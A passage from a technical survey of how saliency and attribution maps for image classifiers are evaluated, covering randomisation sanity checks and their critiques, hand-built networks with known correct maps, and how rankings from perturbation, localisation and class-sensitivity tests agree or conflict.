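Their arguments show that a faithful map need not change completely. They are much less convincing in defending Guided Backprop, because they depend on parts of the network keeping their learned weights, and Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same even when every layer was reinitialised. Nie and colleagues' proof that Guided Backprop recovers the image from random filters explains this result better.

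Its success in the perturbation test doesn't show that its maps report what the network used, either. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so a map of that object's edges will highlight patches that matter. Averaging over patches also favors maps whose high values cluster together, whereas the gradient's noise may leave its patch averages nearly equal.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise another objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that the image itself confounds the test, because it can shape the maps of both the trained and the random network. They designed tasks to control for this, and on them Guided Backprop did as well as the plain gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes these tasks as combining several objects, or parts of objects, in one image. A method's failure on ordinary photographs may therefore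 be due to the photographs as well as the method.

### Revised tests, and where the dispute stands

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the test with two new versions, which they introduced in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and presented again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The smooth version averages each map over several perturbed copies of the input before comparing maps, which reduces the effect of noise. The efficient version replaces the comparison with a check of whether a map's complexity, measured by discrete entropy, rises after full randomisation.

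The efficient version deals directly with the noise problem. A map of pure noise is about equally complex before and after the network is randomized, so it should no longer do well. But the test assumes that a random network produces a more complex map, which need not hold for every network and method. The drawback of the smooth version is that it changes what is being tested. For the plain gradient, averaging over noisy copies of the image produces SmoothGrad, a separate attribution method, so a pass is little evidence about the gradient map people would look at. Hedström and colleagues report that the new versions are more reliable.

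Researchers still use the original test, usually with reservations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the Network Backward* includes the cascade but leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. Zimmermann and Loho also know of this criticism, but they keep structural similarity as one of three measures and call the test a complementary diagnostic. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) interprets large changes in the maps in the usual way, as a sign that the maps depend on learned weights.

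Whether a map passes a randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study that includes medical images, one kind of map had a negative rank correlation with its original after full randomisation, and the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Its cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which alone would suggest a clear failure. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

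The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, and they would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. They reject ranking methods by how much their maps change, and they seem right to do so. In the published abstract, which is milder than the preprint's, they warn against over-interpreting the test as a primary criterion. It is still hard to trust a method whose map stays the same when every layer is randomised. But some maps change partly, as LRP's often do, and nobody has established how much a faithful map should change.

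### Networks with known answers

Both kinds of test would be easier to judge if the correct map were known. Some researchers have built datasets, such as CLEVR-XAI, in which they decide which features go with which label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that a network trained on such data may not use the intended features. In their demonstration, the designed evidence lay at both the centre and the edge of the image, but a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of this network would omit half of the supposed ground truth.

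They therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it reports which of several colours covers the most pixels. It recognises a colour by checking the red, green and blue values separately. For each one, a few ReLUs produce 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 otherwise:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

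After another ReLU, the sum $I_R+I_G+I_B-2$ is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the count for each colour is its logit. Every pixel of the target colour therefore adds the same amount to that logit. Because of the softmax, pixels of the other target colours lower the class's probability, so the correct map also has negative values.

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how much of each map's relevance falls on the correct pixels and how much of the correct area the map covers. They combined the two into an $F_1$ score and set 0.5 as the pass mark. A method that fails can't be called faithful on every network, though one that passes may still be unfaithful elsewhere.

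- Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey with 20 in each channel instead of 0. With a black baseline, even background pixels differ from the baseline, so they can receive relevance.
- DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but mixed up their signs. It gave both positive and negative relevance to neighbouring pixels of the same colour.
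- Grad-CAM passed as a detector of positive evidence, which is all it claims to find. Its coverage was high, but enlarging the coarse map blurred it and lowered its precision.

The Integrated Gradients result is the most useful in practice because many people leave the baseline at black without thinking about it. The results for gradient methods may not carry over to trained networks. A pixel of exactly the right colour is at the peak of a narrow spike, where the slope is +1 on one side and −1 on the other, so the sign of the gradient depends on how the software treats a ReLU at zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

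They also used the network to evaluate the perturbation tests. A hand-built network ignores colours it wasn't built to recognise, whereas a trained network may react unpredictably to anything new. To imitate this, they added channels that respond to unrecognised colours and feed the later layers through random connections. They then ranked the attribution methods by each perturbation test and by the ground truth, and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. Sensitivity-N, the third test, checks whether the relevance of random sets of pixels matches the change in output when those pixels are removed.

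| Reaction to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

With the unpredictable reaction, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. This suggests that insertion may not fix deletion's problems, though the experiment used a simulated reaction and a very simple task. Even without the reaction, insertion reached only 0.42. In that case, several methods' insertion curves overlapped, so tiny differences probably determined their order.

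### How far the rankings agree

Deng and colleagues scored the same methods on localisation and class sensitivity. For localisation, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the object's bounding box contains and measured the share that fell inside the box. They used more than 5,000 ImageNet images whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture, so randomly chosen pixels would score below 0.33. For class sensitivity, they measured the distance between VGG19 maps for two classes on 1,000 images and looked at examples. Their own method, MIP-IN, trains an inverse for each layer and, on ImageNet, stops at the top convolutional layer.

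| Method | Localisation, VGG19 | Localisation, ResNet-50 | Does the map change with the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIP-IN | 0.648 | 0.662 | yes |
| SmoothGrad | 0.518 | 0.541 | yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.427 | 0.441 | no |
| Guided Backprop | 0.398 | 0.456 | no |
| Gradient | 0.345 | 0.368 | yes |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.307 | 0.292 | yes |
| DeconvNet | 0.226 | 0.263 | no |

Guided Backprop's maps hardly change with the class, yet they locate objects considerably better than the epsilon rule's maps, which do change with the class but locate objects no better than random pixels might. The average distance between maps for different classes can also be misleading. It was fairly large for Deep Taylor, but only because the map is entirely zero for a class with a negative logit. When both logits had the same sign, the two maps were almost identical.

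Guided Backprop also beat the plain gradient in Binder and colleagues' perturbation test, but the gradient did better in the randomisation test. For these two methods, perturbation therefore gives the same ranking as localisation, and randomisation gives the same ranking as class sensitivity. This is probably because the localisation and perturbation tests score one map at a time, mostly on photographs with a single main object, so they hardly penalise a map that ignores the class. The class sensitivity and randomisation tests compare two maps of the same photograph, and noise can make those maps differ even when they don't really depend on the class or the weights. When localisation and perturbation agree, it may be because they share a weakness.

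Other comparisons show much less agreement. *Playing the Network Backward* scored six versions of attribution methods on ViT-B/16 (results given earlier). Their rankings by the share of relevance inside the object's outline and by pixel flipping have a correlation of about 0.5. Much of this correlation comes from the plain gradient, which ranked last on both. Without the plain gradient, the correlation drops to about 0.15, and the correlation between the pointing game and pixel flipping is −0.2.

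Pointing game and pixel flipping scores diverge more sharply in Zimmermann and Loho's VGG-16 results, where their correlation is −0.43 across the six versions listed earlier, leaving out the random map. Each of these correlations is based on only five or six entries, so the exact values mean little. Reversals within a single method are better evidence. SplitCAM scored best in the pointing game at a late layer but did much better in pixel flipping at an earlier one.

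Randomisation results don't reliably agree with perturbation results either. When Zimmermann and Loho randomised the network, the version of SplitLRP read at layer 26 changed more than the other versions by all three of their similarity measures, yet it did slightly worse than a random map in pixel flipping. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods had strong perturbation scores, but their maps barely changed in cosine similarity after randomisation, so the paper treats those scores with caution.

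Even perturbation tests can disagree among themselves if they explain different classes, as Iwana and colleagues' two patch-masking experiments did about Guided Grad-CAM.
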